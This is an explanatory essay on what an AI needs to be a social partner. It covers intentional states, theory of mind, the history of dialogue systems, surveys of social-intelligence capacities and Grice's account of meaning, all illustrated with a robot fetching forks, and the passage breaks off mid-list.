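# What an AI needs to be a social partner: conveying meaning and inferring intentions

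## What is a social partner, and what are intentional states?

Social artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that builds machines to interact with people roughly as people interact with each other, by talking, watching, taking turns and doing things together. Such a machine is a social partner, an agent that interacts with a person and adjusts to that person. A tool, by contrast, is something a person operates. An oven that heats up when its owner says "two hundred degrees" is still a tool, because the owner is operating it by speaking instead of turning a dial.

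A person comes out of the kitchen carrying plates and says to a household robot, "Could you get the forks?" Taken literally, this is a question about whether the robot is able to get them, but the robot has to recognize it as a request. It also has to work out how many forks to bring, which depends on who is eating, and nobody has told it that. The number of plates is a clue, if the robot can count them and none of them is for serving. It must also work out which forks to bring, where to put them, and whether the person knows that half of them are still in the dishwasher.

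The robot also has to communicate with the person, whose hands are full and who wants to know that it heard, took the words as a request and will act on them now. Saying "Sure" would be enough, and turning at once towards the drawer might be too. If there are six guests and five clean forks, the robot should mention it before everyone sits down. If it can't tell whether the person means dinner forks or dessert forks, it can ask, but if it asks about everything, fetching the forks oneself would be less trouble.

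People manage exchanges like this all day and hardly notice. Kopp and Krämer (2021), in *Revisiting Human-Agent Communication*, give a reason why such exchanges are hard for machines. Drawing on communication research, they argue that the receiver builds an interpretation from the signal, the situation and whatever is already on the receiver's mind. The sender cannot control or observe this process, so the sender guesses how the other will interpret the words, watches the reaction and adjusts, while the other does the same in return. Engineers have instead mostly treated communication as a code, in which the sender packs a meaning into a signal and the receiver unpacks it.

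The idea that speaker and listener work as one unit is older than the term "artificial intelligence". *Artificial Intelligence for a Social World*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, traces it to the Macy Conferences on cybernetics (1946–1953), where participants discussed feedback loops between speaker and listener. The essay criticizes AI for taking its founding story from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop instead, and with it the goal of making machines as autonomous as humans, even though humans depend on each other.

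Whether a machine is a partner or a tool depends more on the interaction than on the hardware. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that people can be supervisors, operators, peers or bystanders to the same system. The fork-fetching robot is a tool for a technician who steers it with a joystick. It has to be more than a tool for the person with the plates, because what this person knows, wants and expects will change during the evening.

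### Beliefs, desires and intentions

An intentional state is a mental state that is about something. Franz Brentano brought this philosophical idea into modern use in 1874. The term is easily confused with "intention", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that its root idea is of a mind aimed at an object, like a bow. Intending is one way for a mind to be aimed at something, as are believing, hoping, fearing and loving.

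Three intentional states matter most for the person with the plates:

- a belief: the forks are in the top drawer;
- a desire: dinner should start while the food is hot;
- an intention: to lay the table before the guests sit down.

The belief is false if the forks are in the dishwasher. The desire can be unsatisfied but not false, and the person can also have a conflicting desire, such as wanting to wait for a late guest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes an element of commitment that distinguishes an intention from whichever desire is strongest. Bratman (1987), whose philosophical work underlies much of the engineering described below, treats intentions as parts of plans, which are partial and leave some details undecided. In the kitchen, the person has settled on laying the table but left open who brings the cutlery, and the request to the robot fills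 that gap.

The word "intention" has three related forms. Someone can intend to have the table ready by seven, carry plates with the intention of laying the table, and carry them intentionally. Philosophers disagree about which of these explains the others. A more practical difficulty for an observer is that people also cause effects they foresee but do not intend. The person carrying the plates knows they are blocking the hallway, but that is not their aim. A robot that assumed every predictable effect of an action was intended would conclude that the person wanted to block the hallway.

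Intentional states have two further properties that make them awkward to store in a machine. First, their objects need not exist. The person may be laying a place for a guest who cancelled an hour ago. Second, they depend on how the person thinks of the object. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Ava believes that Hesperus is shining but not that Phosphorus is, although both names refer to the same planet. The person may similarly know that the new neighbour is coming to dinner without knowing that the neighbour is the vegetarian a friend once mentioned. A robot that merges the two descriptions into one entry would describe the neighbour correctly but misrepresent what the person believes.

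### Intending to communicate

A communicative intention is an intention to affect a hearer partly by getting the hearer to recognise that very intention. Someone who asks "Could you get the forks?" has such an intention, and it can't succeed unless the hearer notices it, whereas an intention to lay the table can succeed without anyone noticing. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed a first version of this definition in 1957. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006) lists three features of communicative intentions: they are directed at an addressee, they are overt, and the addressee's recognition is enough to fulfil them.

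Suppose the person leaves the cutlery drawer ajar, hoping the robot will notice and draw its own conclusion, but would rather not be seen doing it. The robot may well bring forks, but this isn't communication in Grice's sense, because the plan works only if the robot doesn't recognize the intention behind it. If the robot instead understands a request for forks but declines because its battery is nearly flat, the communication has still succeeded.

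Grice at first required a response from the hearer beyond understanding, typically a new belief. The philosopher John Searle argued that understanding is enough, and most writers have agreed. Searle's account helps machine builders because it separates failures of understanding, as when a robot mishears a request and brings spoons, from failures of cooperation, as when it understands the request but ignores it. The two kinds of failure have different remedies.

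Stone's *Communicative Intentions and Conversational Processes in Human-Human and Human-Computer Dialogue* uses this account to specify what a dialogue system must do. The system forms a suitable communicative intention when it speaks and recognises the intention behind the other party's words when it listens. When both sides succeed, they end up considering the same intention. How the hearer infers speaker meaning (what the speaker intends to convey) from the words is a large subject of its own.

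### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Recognising an intention requires being able to attribute mental states to others and use them to explain and predict their behaviour. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, or mentalizing. The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them lets us predict what others do.

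Their experiment used Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas that were, for example, too high up or behind a box. Then she chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. The trainer left the room while she chose, to avoid giving the answer away. Sarah was right on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on the same problem, in which the man had to take heavy cement blocks off a box before moving it.

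Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah had attributed a purpose and some knowledge to the man, but they acknowledged that this first experiment could not prove it. They listed other explanations, which could also apply when a machine does something similar. Sarah might have matched objects in the photograph to objects in the film, but they ruled this out because every object appeared in every scene. She might have completed a familiar sequence from her own life in a cage. Or she might have picked what she herself would do in the man's place, which requires understanding his purpose but not what he knows. A robot could bring forks for any of these reasons. For example, it may have a record of a thousand dinners in which forks followed plates, which would be enough for it to bring them on an ordinary evening.

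Attributions can nest. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* counts the levels in the usual way, starting at zero with plain facts. "The forks are in the dishwasher" is zero-order. "She believes the forks are in the drawer" is a first-order attribution. "She believes that the robot knows how many guests are coming" is second-order, and it explains why her request contained no number. Premack and Woodruff put the human limit at about four steps, after which people become uncomfortable.

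The standard test of first-order theory of mind measures understanding of false belief. In the best-known version, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used in 1985, a child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally then comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

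The right answer is the basket. Sally's belief has to be false because, if it were true, a child could answer correctly by saying where the marble is, without thinking about Sally at all. In the 1985 study, 23 of 27 children without a diagnosis answered correctly, as did 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome and 4 of 20 autistic children. Some autistic children pass in every study of this kind, and researchers have become less sure how much of autism the result explains. In the kitchen example, if the robot moved the forks while the person was out, it should expect the person to go to the drawer.

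A second-order version adds one more observer. In the story that *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* uses, Ayla moves a chocolate from a drawer to a toy box and does not notice Murat watching through the window. The question is where Ayla thinks Murat will look. The answer is the drawer, although Murat will look in the toy box, where the chocolate is. Children typically pass the verbal first-order test at around four and the second-order one about two years later. Language models now routinely pass written versions of the Sally-Anne story, but researchers disagree about what that proves.

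### Text, voice and bodies

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a vast amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word. It produces an answer by repeatedly predicting what comes next and adding each prediction to the text. Further training shapes it to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

A system's channels determine how much of the kitchen exchange it receives. A text system gets five typed words and a question mark. A voice system also gets tone, hesitation and timing, and it has to handle interruptions. An embodied system has either an animated body on a screen or a physical one, and if it has a camera, it can see the plates and where the person is looking. Its body also conveys meaning to the person, whether or not its designers planned for that, as when a robot stands still after a request.

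### From ELIZA to language models

Designers have disagreed for sixty years over whether a conversational machine needs an explicit record of its partner's mental states, meaning a place in the program where one could look up what the system takes the person to believe or want. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum presented at MIT in 1966, had no such record. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and inserted parts of the sentence into ready-made replies, so "I need forks" might come back as "Why do you need forks?" It then searched the user's answer for the next keyword and did nothing else with it.

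Plan-based dialogue systems, by contrast, treated an utterance as a step in somebody's plan and tried to infer the plan from the words. Kopp and Krämer describe systems that processed each utterance against the plan shared by the user and the system and against the current focus of attention. One model covered how two parties agree on what a phrase refers to. One party proposes a description, the other judges it and perhaps asks for clarification, and they rephrase it until both accept it. Belief-desire-intention architectures, which owe much to Bratman, gave programs separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions. Mirsky and colleagues note that these architectures represent an agent's own attitudes explicitly and support reasoning about those of others. A robot built this way could store the entry "she believes the forks are in the drawer" and act on it. But engineers had to write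 down the relevant knowledge of kitchens, guests and cutlery by hand, and Kopp and Krämer report that the plan-based attempts proved too complex and too brittle.

Embodied conversational agents added faces, gaze and gesture. According to Issues in Science and Technology, an animated character counts as one only if the system generates its behaviour automatically and adapts it to the human; otherwise it is a cartoon. Many of these agents ran a slow process and a fast one side by side. A prototype called "How Was Your Day?" used a long loop to plan what to say and a shorter one to handle interruptions, give small signs of listening and mirror emotion. If an agent of this kind had explicit mental states, they were part of the slow planning process, and the fast process could produce a well-timed nod without them.

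That may be less of a handicap than it sounds. Children who told stories and did science tasks with a virtual child called Sam behaved much as they do with real classmates, though they knew Sam was not one. So people will treat a machine as a partner on fairly weak evidence, and we can learn little from this about what the machine represents.

Statistical dialogue systems, the next generation, contain a component called a belief tracker, which stores the system's own beliefs, not the user's, as a set of probabilities over what the user might want. Suppose a voice assistant assigns equal probability to "forks" and "corks", and its speech recogniser outputs "forks" four times as often when the user says "forks" as when the user says "corks". If the recogniser then outputs "forks", the tracker moves from 50–50 to 80–20. A second component, the policy, determines whether 80 per cent is enough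 to act on or whether to ask the user. Researchers formalised this as decision-making under uncertainty and used reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards, to improve the policy. These systems explicitly represent one of the user's mental states, the goal, but only as a choice from a list that the designers drew up. They don't represent the user's beliefs about the forks or about the assistant.

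Language models have neither the list nor the separate components. Their basic design has no part reserved for the partner's beliefs or goals, so any information about the partner is spread across the model's internal activity and the text of the conversation so far. Kopp and Krämer, writing when GPT-3 was the largest such model, judged that the social intelligence behind conversation was completely missing. That judgement is now dated, because current models interpret instructions and explain people's behaviour far better than GPT-3 did. A narrower criticism from Mirsky and colleagues has held up better. They argue that a model can give a plausible account of someone's intentions without keeping to it, or without revising it properly when new evidence comes in.

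Their suggested remedy reuses some of the older methods. A language model would propose interpretations, and an explicit record would store each one with its evidence and the remaining doubt. In the kitchen, the model might infer from the stack of plates that six people are eating. The record would list six, with the plates as evidence, and change to seven when the person shouts from the dining room that Tom is coming after all.

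## Which capacities do surveys of social AI list, and what do they find hard?

The kitchen robot has to notice the plates, work out what the person believes about the forks, remember who is coming and answer in time. Researchers have tried to turn examples like this into general lists of what a social partner needs. Most of these lists have two parts, understanding people and acting wisely in dealing with them, which go back at least to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1920 definition of social intelligence. A robot with only the first could know which forks the person wants but fail to fetch them. Later psychologists did not always include both parts, according to *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (Liu, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 176 papers on systems that combine a language model with video or sound.

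### The lists

Mathur, Liang and Morency (2024), in *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents*, name six competencies:

- social perception: picking up socially relevant information from the senses, such as tension in someone's body language;
- social knowledge: knowing facts and norms, for instance that people keep quiet in a library but yell at a hockey match;
- social memory: storing and recalling such knowledge about oneself and others;
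- social reasoning: drawing conclusions from social signals with the help of common sense;
- social creativity: thinking through how a social situation could have gone differently;
- social interaction: taking part in an exchange in which each side keeps adjusting to the other.

They took the first five from a validated psychological model of human social intelligence and added interaction themselves. Separately, they searched the literature, downloading records of about 161,000 computer science papers that matched "social" and a term such as "agent" or "model". They narrowed these down to 3,257 papers from leading venues between 1979 and 2023 and examined 120 of those, chosen largely by citation count. They call their paper a position paper, not an exhaustive survey. We can use the search to see what the field has worked on, but not to judge whether six is the right number of capacities.

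"Creativity" is an odd name for the fifth item, which Mathur and colleagues say others call theory of mind. Liu and colleagues sorted their 176 papers under the same six headings, but they counted a system as creative if it produced something new that worked socially, and they put inferring intentions under reasoning. So the same ability may appear under different headings in two surveys, even when both use the same list of headings.

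*Towards Social AI* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists only three capabilities, which it derives from party games in which players hide their roles. For example, player A watches several rounds of discussion and concludes that B and C are allies because they trust each other, and that D is probably an enemy because D is evasive. To reach this conclusion, A has to combine what people say with their faces and gestures (multimodal cues), track who is addressing, interrupting or supporting whom (multi-party dynamics), and consider both what individual players believe and what they all take for granted, such as the rules (beliefs). The survey covers only understanding, on the grounds that a machine must understand social situations before it can behave well in them. This is a reasonable way to limit a survey, but it leaves out speaking, which player A would usually have to do to win.

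Fan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence*, review cognitive science and then AI, and divide the subject into social perception, theory of mind and social interaction. Kopp and Krämer have the shortest list. Its first item is mentalizing, and its second is joint co-construction, their name for the way partners guess, watch for a reaction and adjust. For example, a robot holds up a dessert fork, the person shakes their head, and the robot reaches for a dinner fork, so neither has to specify the fork in advance. Kopp and Krämer criticize engineers for building systems that instead do all their processing first and then deliver one self-contained answer.

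Two lists from 2026 cover language model agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. One is *The SURE Framework* (sense, understand, remember and engage), a Microsoft proposal that Hernandez, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) presented in April at workshops of CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They propose that an agent should sense the user's mental and emotional state, infer the user's beliefs and intentions, remember preferences and history between conversations, and respond with suitable timing and tone. They also argue that a lack of social intelligence, not of reasoning, is the main thing that keeps agents from becoming real collaborators. This claim is hard to test because working out what somebody believes is itself a kind of reasoning.

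The other list comes from a November 2026 report by researchers on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. Mirsky and colleagues name five challenges and illustrate them with a personal assistant that has access to someone's calendar and email and is supposed to organise a busy week:

- It has to understand the person, for example by telling a lasting preference from a temporary constraint.
- It has to manage authority. It may move a routine appointment on its own but perhaps not cancel an important meeting, and if it asks permission for everything, it is not much use.
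- It has to handle disagreement and explain itself.
- It has to cope with strategic influence, because other people may misstate their constraints to get a better slot, and because the assistant could itself steer the user by choosing what to mention.
- It has to learn from corrections while the user learns when to rely on it.

Finally, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, built their list by asking experts, 23 of whom took part in at least one stage. They started from eight theories of human social intelligence, recent reviews and ten long interviews, and arrived at 11 dimensions in four groups: cognition, interaction, learning from experience, and norms. Nine experts then compared the dimensions in pairs to weight them by importance. Qi and colleagues used only the comparisons from the seven experts who were consistent enough, since someone who ranks A above B and B above C shouldn't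 also rank C above A.

| List | Understanding people | Acting towards them | Memory and learning | Authority and disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kopp and Krämer | mentalizing | joint co-construction | – | – |
| Fan and colleagues | perception, theory of mind | interaction | – | – |
| Mathur and colleagues (2024) | perception, knowledge, reasoning, creativity | interaction | memory | – |
| Lee and colleagues | multimodal cues, multi-party dynamics, beliefs | outside their scope | – | – |
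| Hernandez and colleagues | sense, understand | engage | remember | – |
| Qi and colleagues | perception, understanding | communication, use of emotion, relationships, self-consistency | imitation, learning from feedback | – |
| Mirsky and colleagues | understanding people | explanation, influence | two-way learning | both |

All seven lists include understanding people, and six include some form of action. Memory is less common. Kopp and Krämer left it out because they were writing about short encounters, although they consider long-term interaction the eventual goal.

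Only the AAMAS report, named after the agents community that produced it, lists authority and disagreement separately, probably because of its date. The voice assistants of 2021 mostly answered questions and followed instructions, so there was little reason to ask what they could do unprompted. That question comes up once a machine can act at length on someone's behalf. For example, if the clean forks run out, may the robot stop the dishwasher mid-cycle to get the others? Different kinds of disagreement also call for different responses. If the robot counts seven guests and the person says six, somebody should check. If they have different ideas about how to fit everyone around the table, they should compare the ideas. If one host wants to start eating and the other wants to wait for Tom, knowing more about where Tom is may not settle it, and the hosts have to negotiate.

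### Understanding gets more attention than conveying

The experts consider perceiving and understanding people about as important to social intelligence as interacting with them. Qi and colleagues' weights total 36 per cent for perception and understanding and 37 per cent for the four dimensions of interaction. Communication alone accounts for 16 per cent, more than any other dimension except understanding.

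Liu and colleagues reviewed 176 papers. All of them involved social perception, 98 per cent involved social knowledge and 95 per cent involved social reasoning, but only 42 per cent involved social interaction. In 57 per cent of the papers, the system analysed people's behaviour as an outside observer. In another 23 per cent it responded when addressed, and in the remaining 20 per cent it took an active part, for instance by giving instructions or setting goals.

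These figures overstate the imbalance somewhat. Liu and colleagues searched for terms such as "video understanding" and "speech analysis" and included only systems that process non-verbal cues, so perception was bound to reach 100 per cent. A search for "robot gesture generation" would have found different papers. But the selection doesn't explain why so few of the systems that can perceive people also interact with them.

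Surveys also tend to put conveying meaning under broader headings. Most lists include it in "interaction" or "engagement", which can cover anything from taking turns to handing over a fork. Qi and colleagues do test communication separately, and both people and models scored lower on it than on any of the other 10 dimensions. Five leading models from spring 2026 got 43 per cent right on average, and 14 Chinese adults got 52 per cent. One question involves ranking greetings for a first meeting, including a bow of 180 degrees. Ten of the 14 people ranked the bow last. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never ranked it last, and GPT-5.5's explanation was that the bow expressed politeness.

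I would not be the first to find twelve questions a thin basis for a verdict on communication.

The test divides communication into six facets, with only about two questions on each. On multi-turn conversation, one model got every question right and another got every question wrong. The test also measures only indirectly how well models convey meaning, because they rank replies that someone else wrote.

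### Rapport and the majority vote

Mathur and colleagues describe four difficulties that they consider particular to social AI. One is that the things a social partner should recognise, such as rapport, are ambiguous. A person exists whatever anybody thinks, but someone is a friend or a stranger only because people see each other that way, and rapport depends on people's perceptions in the same way. Psychologists have proposed measuring rapport as a combination of mutual attention, positivity and coordination, but these terms are also vague. The two people in a conversation may also judge their rapport differently from an outsider who watches a recording of it.

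Labeling emotions causes similar trouble. Lee and colleagues point out that a short list of emotions misses nuances, while a long one makes annotators (the people who label the data) disagree about nearly identical categories. Annotators may also perceive a different emotion from the one the speaker meant to express.

Developers commonly settle such disagreements by majority vote and train the model on the winning label, which loses information. In an invented example, five annotators watch four clips of two colleagues and say whether the colleagues have rapport.

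| Clip | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Eva | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They laugh about a film | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One teases the other for being late | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| They keep interrupting each other | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| They work side by side in silence | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |

A model that reproduces the last column perfectly scores 100 per cent. It agrees with Ana, Ben and Carla on all four clips, but with Dev and Eva on only one. Dev and Eva agree with each other every time, which suggests that their answers are not the random slips that a vote tends to cancel out. They seem to look for calm where the others look for banter, and the vote removes their idea of rapport from the data.

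Recording the share of "yes" answers instead (100, 60, 60 and 40 per cent) would show that people disagreed, but only the individual ratings show that the same two people dissented each time. A robot that works for Dev would need those ratings, because without them it might interrupt Dev in an attempt to be friendly.

Mathur and colleagues suggest replacing fixed labels with descriptions in ordinary language, which a model could adjust as it learns more. The description "Dev finds the silence companionable" gives more information than the label "rapport: no". Such descriptions also take more work to collect, and a trained annotator can already spend over an hour on each minute of video.

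Expert judgement doesn't solve the problem. In Qi and colleagues' test, an answer is correct only if it matches the experts' ranking of three replies, and the 14 human participants matched it about 70 per cent of the time. We can't tell from the score how often they misjudged the situation and how often they disagreed with the experts. Mirsky and colleagues see the same danger when several people share an assistant, because if it combines their wishes into a single recommendation, nobody can see whose priorities prevailed.

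### Pauses, patients and eyebrows

Another difficulty is that small signals can make a large difference. Mathur and colleagues mention that a pause a tenth of a second longer than usual can indicate reluctance. If the person with the plates asks a guest to help and the guest says "Sure" a little late, the robot should perhaps fetch the forks itself. The absence of something can also be a signal, as when someone avoids eye contact or doesn't answer a question. Most machine learning models learn from what is present in their data, so they are poorly prepared to detect such absences.

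Common engineering practice makes this problem worse. In 171 of the 176 papers Liu and colleagues surveyed, the language model received text. The systems usually converted sound and video into transcripts, captions or still images first, and a plain transcript of "Sure" leaves out the pause.

The third difficulty is handling multiple perspectives that change and influence each other. Mathur and colleagues give the example of a hospital patient and an assistive agent who meet from time to time. The patient might welcome reminders to drink on Monday, but by Thursday may find them patronising and give short answers. The agent could mistake these for signs of tiredness and respond with even more reminders. To correct its mistake, the agent would have to track how the patient sees it as well as how the patient feels.

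The last difficulty is agency and adaptation, because a social partner has goals and must learn from experience how to reach them. Developers can define success precisely for many other tasks. For example, they can score a program that finds objects in pictures by measuring how far the box it draws around each object is from the correct box. A social partner may have to learn from a single eyebrow raised in disapproval. It has to notice the gesture, work out what it referred to, and consider that it may mean something else in another culture. It can't rely on people to explain, because they don't want to give feedback constantly and may not know what it is trying to achieve.

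All four difficulties concern what a machine has to learn or represent. The amount of computation required is a separate obstacle, because inferring intentions is provably intractable in general.

### Complaints that have aged, and some that have not

In 2021 Kopp and Krämer wrote that no system could hold a "half-decent" coherent conversation with a human. They were thinking of navigation systems, smart speakers and phone assistants, which responded directly to instructions, and of trained dialogue models, whose answers were often vague or off the point. Language models now hold long, coherent conversations on almost any subject, and Mirsky and colleagues take this fluency for granted.

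In 2024, Mathur and colleagues reported weaknesses in social knowledge and reasoning, based on studies from 2022 and 2023. Those weaknesses have also shrunk, at least on written tests. The five models that Qi and colleagues tested in 2026 matched the experts' rankings 75 per cent of the time on average, slightly more often than the human participants did.

A third claim is harder to judge. Kopp and Krämer argued that a system can't learn what it needs to know about its partner from data alone before they talk, and that the two have to build up this knowledge together during the conversation. This is still true in one sense, because training data can't reveal what Tom wants to eat tonight. But a language model can learn this from the conversation and use it a few sentences later, without the special mechanisms for co-construction that Kopp and Krämer had in mind. It is less clear whether it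 does so reliably over weeks.

Papers from 2026 repeat several older complaints. Mirsky and colleagues start their report from one of them, that fluent talk doesn't prove shared understanding. Another complaint is about testing. In 2024, Mathur and colleagues objected that much of the progress had come on static data, cut off from its physical and social context. In 2025, Liu and colleagues found that half of the 176 papers they reviewed evaluated the system only with benchmarks and technical measures, without asking any users. Mirsky and colleagues now want tests of whether an agent anticipates what people need, asks when it should and recovers from misunderstandings, with different partners and over time. *SocialArena*, a benchmark from October 2026, still describes the evaluation of social intelligence as fragmented, with most tests covering one or a few isolated abilities.

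Long-term behaviour is a neglected subject. Only 8.5 per cent of the papers Liu and colleagues surveyed dealt with it, and most covered a single moment or session. Mirsky and colleagues want to know whether an agent retains corrections, and whether the person still has the relevant skills once the agent is gone.

Robots have further to go than chatbots. The November 2026 survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* treats physical collaboration with people as a capability that has yet to mature. It lists open problems that include coordinating without explicit agreement, sharing out responsibility and recovering from a partner's mistakes. If the person in the kitchen puts the knives on the wrong side, the robot would have to decide whether the mistake matters enough to step in without being asked.

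### What the public counts as social intelligence

Many people think that socially intelligent machines already exist. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 200 US adults conducted in April 2026. Of these, 89 per cent said they had interacted with an AI agent that they perceived as socially intelligent, nearly always a chatbot, and 63.5 per cent agreed that current AI agents in general have social intelligence.

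The participants also described in their own words what made an agent seem socially intelligent, or what it would take to convince them. The most common answers were:

- managing the flow of a conversation (36 per cent);
- communicating in a natural, human-like way (31.5 per cent);
- grasping the current situation or what the user wants (30 per cent);
- recognising emotions (29.5 per cent);
- expressing empathy (27 per cent);
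- offering help unprompted (25 per cent).

Only 12 per cent mentioned remembering things from one session to the next, although the SURE framework devotes one of its four parts to this. The categories do not include authority or disagreement. Two participants rejected the whole idea because they thought social intelligence requires real feeling or understanding.

The public's list starts with how the agent talks, which the researchers' lists cover least. The survey question partly explains this, because people can observe how a chatbot talks but not how it represents their beliefs, and they may notice its memory only when it forgets something. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated current agents 3.95 for being pleasant and sociable but 2.94 for acting with purpose and following their own intentions. Their overall judgement of an agent's social intelligence correlated most strongly with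 how well they thought it recognised and responded to emotions, and least with how purposeful they thought it was.

The sample is limited because participants came from an online platform, half of them used a chatbot every day, and 72.5 per cent had never used a robot. They also read a definition of social intelligence before answering, which may have influenced what they mentioned. Mathur and colleagues do not present the percentages as estimates for the US population.

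Thinking that a machine has social intelligence is also different from wanting one around. The participants rated 12 imagined uses at home and in hospital, and were told to assume the agent would do the job at least as well as an average human. For every use, they were more willing to be glad the service existed for others than to seek it out for themselves, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some may have had no use for the service. They were most keen on a chatbot that would alert them if an elderly parent fell (0.71), and least keen on a remote-controlled robot that would notice when they were overwhelmed with work and suggest a break (0.43).

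## How does an utterance convey more than its words say?

When the robot hears "Could you get the forks?", it has to infer a request for six dinner forks, even though none of the words means "please", "six" or "dinner".

The oldest account of how a hearer works out what a speaker means is the code model, in which the two share a codebook for encoding and decoding messages. Engineers have mostly used this model, and Claude Shannon worked out its mathematics for telephone lines in 1948. *Communicative Learning* (Yuan and Zhu, 2023) explains that Shannon deliberately left out the meaning of messages. His theory calculates how fast a line can carry symbols and assumes that both ends know what the symbols stand for. This is a sensible way to study telephone lines, but according to *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading*, there was no other theoretical model of communication before Grice, so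 people had to use the code model for conversation too.

The words and grammar of "Could you get the forks?" make it a question about ability, and the correct answer is "Yes". A robot that says "Yes" and stays where it is has decoded the sentence correctly but missed the speaker's request for the forks.

The codebook would need two entries for "could you" plus an action. One would give the meaning "please do it". The other would treat the words as a question about ability, since a technician who has just replaced the robot's arm might ask the same question to find out whether the new arm reaches the drawer. Something outside the codebook would have to choose between the two entries. No entry could supply the number six either.

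Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, contrast this with the inferential model, in which a speaker gives evidence that they intend to convey a certain meaning and the hearer infers that meaning from the evidence. The hearer still decodes the words, but they are only one piece of evidence, along with the plates, the hour and the person's full hands. The literal question is useful evidence because a request makes sense only if the hearer can carry it out. Someone who asks whether the robot can do something they already know it can do is probably leading up to a request. The robot could hear every word correctly and still be wrong about this, an error the code model can't account for.

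### Grice's three conditions

In *Meaning* (1957), Grice distinguishes two senses of "mean". In the first, if a patient's spots mean measles, the patient has measles. Steam over a pan means hot water in the same sense. In the second, three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken. The question about the forks has meaning in the second sense, because somebody means something by it.

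Grice then looks for what it takes to mean something in this second sense, and adds conditions as counterexamples turn up. The result spells out the communicative intention described earlier in three parts:

1. The speaker intends to produce a response in the hearer, such as a belief.
2. The speaker intends the hearer to recognise that intention.
3. The speaker intends this recognition to be at least part of the hearer's reason for the response.

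The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives a case that meets all three conditions. You have stopped at a junction at night, and an oncoming driver flashes her headlights. She wants you to believe that your lights are off and to recognize that she wants this, and she expects that recognition to be part of your reason for believing it. Her flashing is evidence about your lights only when you consider why she is doing it.

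Someone who puts on a tail coat may lead onlookers to conclude that he is going to a dance, but he need not intend them to think anything, so the first condition fails. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief near a murder scene does intend the detective to form a belief, but the second condition fails because the plan depends on the detective not noticing that intention. The drawer left ajar in the kitchen example also fails the second condition.

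To illustrate the third condition, Grice compares showing Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being unduly familiar with Mrs X and showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he had come across it by accident, so recognising why somebody showed it to him adds little. The drawing could be a doodle, and Mr X learns something from it only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him, which is why Grice holds that only the person who shows the drawing means something by it.

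Grice later adjusted the conditions for requests, in which the speaker intends the hearer to form an intention. The person with the plates therefore intends the robot to decide to get the forks, to recognise that the person wants this, and to decide partly for that reason.

Sperber and Wilson (2015), in *Beyond Speaker's Meaning*, would drop the third condition because there is no sharp line between showing and meaning. In one of Grice's own examples, somebody answers an invitation to play squash by displaying a bandaged leg. The bandage is some evidence that they can't play, and displaying it in answer to the invitation adds to that evidence. A plaster cast would be nearly enough evidence by itself. Mixed cases like this are common in kitchens. If the person holds up a fork with egg on it, the egg shows that the fork is dirty, but the robot has to infer that the person wants a clean one.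 A robot that handled showing and telling in separate modules would have trouble with this case, so dropping the condition seems right, at least for engineering purposes.

### The cooperative principle and its maxims

The three conditions define what it is to mean something, but they don't tell a hearer how to find out what a speaker means. For that, Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, proposes the cooperative principle: contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Four groups of maxims spell it out:

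- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true. Don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief and be orderly.

The maxims also have counterparts outside conversation. If you are helping someone mend a car and they need four screws, you should hand over four, not two or six. Someone who needs sugar for a cake doesn't expect to be handed salt or a good book.

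People often break the maxims, and much of what they convey depends on how they do it. They may break one quietly, which can mislead the hearer. They may openly opt out, for instance by saying "My lips are sealed". They may also break one maxim because it clashes with another. Suppose a traveller planning a trip asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". The traveller needs more detail, but the speaker could only have guessed at it, so the reply conveys that the speaker doesn't know the town. Finally, people may flout a maxim, breaking it so blatantly that the hearer has to look for a reason.

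Grice's best-known example of flouting is a reference for a former pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The letter contains only two pieces of information, that the pupil's English is excellent and that he attended tutorials regularly. The reader can work out the rest as follows:

1. The letter gives far less information than a reference for a philosophy job should, so it appears to break the maxim of quantity.
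2. The writer is not refusing to cooperate, because then there would have been no reason to write at all.
3. The writer is not short of information either. The applicant was the writer's own pupil, and the writer knows that the reader wants more than this.
4. The writer must therefore want to convey something that they are reluctant to put on paper.
5. This makes sense only if the writer thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy.
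6. The writer knows that the reader can work this out and has done nothing to prevent it.

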